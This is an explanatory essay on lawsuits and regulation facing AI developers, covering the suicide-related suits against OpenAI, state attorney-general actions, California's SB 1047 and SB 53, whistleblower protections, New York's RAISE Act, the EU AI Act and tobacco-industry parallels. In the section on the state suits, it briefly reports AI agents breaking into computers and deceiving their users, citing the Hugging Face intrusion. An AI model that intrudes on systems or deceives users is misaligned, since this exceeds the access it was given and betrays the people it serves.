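OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. TechSpot reports that the company blames misuse, points to terms that forbid users to ask for advice about suicide, and says the complaint quotes selectively from the chats. OpenAI also told the court that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company promised to start with the facts and argue its case respectfully.

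Tobacco companies also blamed their customers, arguing that smokers had accepted a known risk. They could hardly blame misuse, because cigarettes harm people who smoke them as intended. A chatbot may be harmless to most users and dangerous to a few, so each family that sues has to prove what it did to one person.

OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT is a service and not a product, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). This argument could affect all the cases, because someone injured by a defective product can often win without proving that its maker was careless. If ChatGPT is a service, the families would probably have to prove carelessness, and what OpenAI's staff knew and whom they told would matter even more.

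The litigation is growing quickly but is still at an early stage. In February 2026 a San Francisco court grouped twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). By 1 December there were 33, Focal News reported. Judge Ethan Schulman was still approving the families' lead lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). In April a federal judge allowed a related suit over a murder and suicide to continue, deciding only that a parallel state case was no reason to dismiss it, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

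Other families' lawsuits now quote former employees. The *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) quotes Leike's criticism about shiny products, along with Altman's reply that the company had "a lot more to do". Altman's reply may be more useful in court, because it shows that the chief executive had heard the criticism.

### The states use OpenAI's safety promises against it

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October. The eight are from Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Their lawsuits were filed separately but share lawyers and long passages of text. They mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children, and also of collecting children's data without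 proper consent. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users and wants to work with the states.

The states cite OpenAI's largely abandoned nonprofit status and its unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research as evidence that the company presented a false public image. They also cite whistleblowers' warnings, which they argue should have made OpenAI aware of the dangers.

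If this argument succeeds, the safety promises that earn a company trust will become a legal risk. OpenAI gained trust by promising its safety researchers a fifth of its computing power, and the states now offer that promise as evidence that it misled the public. A firm that had never claimed a safety mission would be much harder to accuse of this. The risk could make managers listen when staff say that the company is breaking a public commitment. It could also persuade them to make fewer or vaguer commitments.

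Most of the suits' examples involve suicide, violence, delusions and bad medical or tax advice. But the suits also mention AI agents that break into computers or deceive their users, citing OpenAI's own account of the Hugging Face intrusion. Iowa's suit includes a separate count about how OpenAI tested autonomous agents. A court may therefore have to consider the kind of danger that safety-motivated staff joined the company to prevent.

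### How staff records can matter in court

A company's private records can help a family prove negligence. They matter even more if the family wants punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the company. To win them in California, the family must show by clear and convincing evidence that the company acted with malice, oppression or fraud, and that a senior person took part or approved. An email in which a tester warned an executive, together with the executive's answer, might be enough, but a tester's private worry would not.

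In *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a case about a Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire after a collision, the jury heard about crash tests in which the tank had failed. Harley Copp, who had run Ford's crash testing, testified that senior managers had known about the weakness and gone ahead with production. An appeals court upheld punitive damages in 1981.

State governments used similar evidence against the tobacco industry after individual smokers had lost in court for four decades. Mississippi sued in 1994 to recover the cost of treating sick smokers, so the companies could not reply that the plaintiff had chosen to smoke. Wigand's disclosures, leaked files and millions of pages that courts forced the companies to release made further trials look risky to the companies. Four states settled separately, and in November 1998 the largest companies agreed to pay the other 46 about $206 billion over 25 years,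 restrict their advertising, close their research council and make documents public. The companies continued to sell cigarettes, at higher prices.

The lawsuits against OpenAI could produce a similar archive, because a judge can order a company to hand over internal messages, and former employees who signed confidentiality agreements still cannot ignore a subpoena.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote a legal guide that warns firms against describing dangers in writing. They propose removing the incentive to stay silent by requiring developers to write risk assessments and letting courts compare them with competitors'. A company could then get into trouble for not recording a danger that all its rivals had described.

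Employees may also have to consider their own liability. The Raines are suing up to ten unnamed employees, alleging that they helped cut the tests short or overrode calls for delay. An employee who had objected in writing might be able to use that record in their defense.

### SB 1047, from proposal to veto

California's legislature had tried to require risk assessments well before the Raines sued. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version covered models that used very large amounts of computing power costing more than $100 million. It would have required developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparably severe harm.

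OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that it would drive talent out of California and that such rules should come from the federal government. Two former OpenAI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, publicly criticised that position. In September more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, asked Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill. This letter was harder to sign than *Pacing the Frontier* because OpenAI's staff were contradicting their employer about a particular law.

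In July 2024 Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener dropped a proposed state agency, removed most of the penalties that could apply before any harm had occurred, and narrowed the protection for whistleblowers. Wiener accepted several of these suggestions. Dario Amodei then told Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its drawbacks, though he was not certain.

Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models and could give people a false sense of security. He also wrote that California's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

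### The demand for more evidence

Nobody can collect evidence of a catastrophe that has not happened, so a governor who insists on such evidence will always consider a bill to prevent one premature. Casper and colleagues think companies can exploit this demand for evidence, as tobacco and oil companies did. They ask readers to guess the source of three statements that there was too little evidence to act. One came from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against climate action, and one from a 2024 letter by members of Congress opposing SB 1047.

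The resemblance shows the argument is convenient for industry, but not that it is wrong about AI. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against treating everyone who asks for evidence as an ally of the companies. But they criticise one prominent article calling for evidence-based policy because five of its seventeen authors had business ties that the article did not list.

They also distinguish substantive rules, which limit what a developer may do, such as releasing a certain model, from process rules, which govern how a developer works, for example by requiring tests, records and incident reports. They argue that uncertainty about AI's dangers can be a fair reason to postpone a substantive rule but is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because these produce the missing evidence. By this standard, Newsom had a case against parts of SB 1047 but a poor reason for rejecting its reporting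 requirements.

Casper and colleagues close by quoting S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who helped the company deny the urgency of smoking's risks and later turned against it: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". But Green was describing an industry that already had plenty of proof, while the probability of an AI catastrophe is still uncertain.

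After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Fei-Fei Li, who co-wrote the article that Casper and colleagues criticised, was one of the group's three leaders. In June 2025 the group recommended more transparency, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, and used the histories of tobacco and oil companies to explain why. Wiener built these ideas into a new California bill, SB 53, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

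### What SB 53 kept and dropped

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required, with outside audits | Required and public, without audits |
| Model with an unreasonable risk | No release | No ban |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut a model down | No requirement |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
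| Highest penalties | A percentage of the computing cost of training | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 mostly contains process rules. Its main duties apply to companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Each must publish a framework explaining how it deals with catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The state can fine a company that breaks its own framework.

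Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI did not endorse it, and had asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they followed certain federal or European arrangements. In October 2025 Nathan Calvin of Encode, a nonprofit that had worked on the bill, said OpenAI had used its legal fight with Elon Musk to demand Calvin's private messages about SB 53. OpenAI said it wanted to know who was funding its critics. Joshua Achiam, then its head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that this did not seem great, and that he might be risking his whole career by saying so.

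California's law supports the hopeful view of young regulation in one respect. Safety staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind helped develop voluntary frameworks before any law required them, and California then made a version of that practice compulsory. An engineer who says their company is ignoring its framework can now point to a possible fine as well as bad publicity.

But each company still writes its own framework and may loosen it if it publishes the change and gives its reasons. A $1 million fine would also mean little to Anthropic, which took in that much about every 12 minutes in the first nine months of 2026.

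### Protection for staff who report a danger

SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain employees for reporting a danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the authority to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal channel for reporting such dangers. They must update the person who made the report every month and brief directors and officers every quarter.

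If the company retaliates, the employee must first show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. This would help someone in the position of OpenAI's three dismissed researchers, whose dismissals the company has never explained in detail, but only if they had reported to a protected recipient, and METR is a private organisation.

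The law has other gaps. It protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so a salesperson or ordinary engineer who discovers a danger may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm to one person at a time. Even if SB 53 had been in force in 2024, it probably would not have protected an OpenAI employee who warned that long conversations could endanger suicidal teenagers.

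In May 2025, Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that would cover more people, including contractors. It would also stop companies from using employment agreements to take away the right to report. Grassley cited OpenAI's old exit agreements as one reason for proposing it.

### New York and Europe

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, but only after legislators agreed to drop the ban and bring the text closer to SB 53. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, and a new state office will oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law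 contains no special protection for employees.

The European Union has gone further. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect their models from theft. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a voluntary code on how to comply, while Meta refused. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could impose fines, which can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. For a company with yearly sales of $40 billion, that would be:

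0.03 × $40 billion = $1.2 billion

This is 1,200 times the maximum fine for a violation of SB 53. European whistleblower law now also covers breaches of the AI Act. It protects people who go to the press in some circumstances, though an engineer in San Francisco may find it hard to use.

Casper and colleagues listed 15 process rules and checked which governments had adopted them by February 2025. The EU had adopted nine in full and five in part. The United States had adopted one, a government institute to study AI's risks. California has since adopted versions of several others, including incident reports and whistleblower protection. "Young regulation" therefore describes the US federal government better than it describes the EU or California.

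### Bills in Congress

By the autumn of 2026, Congress had many proposals but had passed no general law on frontier AI. The proposals included the pause that Sanders and Casar had announced and a "kill switch" bill from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. Solender found wide support for the select committee that Senator Ruben Gallego had proposed, although some members feared it would intrude on existing committees' jurisdiction. Moran also warned against haste, writing that "we need AI to flourish".

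Coxon's resignation also gave outside campaigners an opportunity to make their case. Carson (2026) cited it and the Hugging Face intrusion in *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow* to argue for compulsory incident reports, guaranteed access for independent auditors, and binding standards for risky internal tests. He wanted the reports to cover models still in training, and he wanted companies to preserve their logs. SB 53 already requires companies to report some incidents, but generally only those involving injury, death or a clear increase in catastrophic risk, so many failures during testing could be exempt.

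Carson runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and helps to lead Public First Action, a political group that Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has helped to fund a rival group that favours lighter, national rules. Legislators are hearing from both companies through groups that do not carry the companies' names.

Any bill that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Many Democrats told Solender that they would act in 2027 if they won a majority. They won both houses in November, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, but they will still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

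### Philip Morris and the 2009 tobacco law

The United States took decades to regulate cigarettes properly. Congress required a health warning on packs in 1965 and later banned cigarette advertisements from radio and television. The Food and Drug Administration claimed authority over cigarettes in 1996, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had never given it that authority. Congress did in 2009, 55 years after the companies' newspaper advertisement.

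Philip Morris and leading health groups supported the 2009 law, which Philip Morris's competitors called the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". Philip Morris sold about half of the country's cigarettes, and limits on advertising make it harder for smaller brands to win customers from the largest one. New products would need the agency's permission, while those already on sale could mostly stay. The law also prevented the agency from banning all cigarettes or requiring companies to remove all the nicotine from them, and it exempted menthol from a ban on flavoured cigarettes.

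Philip Morris seems to have helped write rules that suited it. But a company that shapes a law to protect its main product can still fail to predict how regulators will use it. This law gave them real power, some of which later hurt Philip Morris's owner, Altria. The agency extended its authority to e-cigarettes in 2016 and used it against Juul in 2022, while Altria still held a stake in Juul.

### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

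In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined a federal law that would go well beyond SB 53. Frontier companies would have to assess their risks, submit to outside tests and accept evaluators inside their offices. The government could block a dangerous training run. After building a much stronger model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

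David Sacks, a technology investor who advises President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that an industry controls the rules or officials supposed to restrain it. The suspicion is reasonable, because a law that applied the same duties to large and small companies could protect the large ones from competition. A fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. If complying cost $50 million a year, for example, that would be 10% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.125% for one that earns $40 billion.

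However, Amodei's plan would let officials stop Anthropic's own training runs, whereas the tobacco law that Philip Morris supported guaranteed that the company could go on selling cigarettes. The waiting period would hurt Anthropic most if it were ahead when the law took effect, but would give it time to catch up if a rival were ahead.

Such a law would help staff whatever Amodei's motives. An employee who wanted a delay could cite a legal deadline instead of the company's mission, and staff could report concerns to an evaluator in the building. But a company can support a strict principle and then ask for lenient details. In 2024 Anthropic wanted California to drop most penalties that could apply before harm occurred. Blocking a training run would also mean acting before harm occurs, so the details Anthropic supports as the law is drafted will show how far its position has changed.
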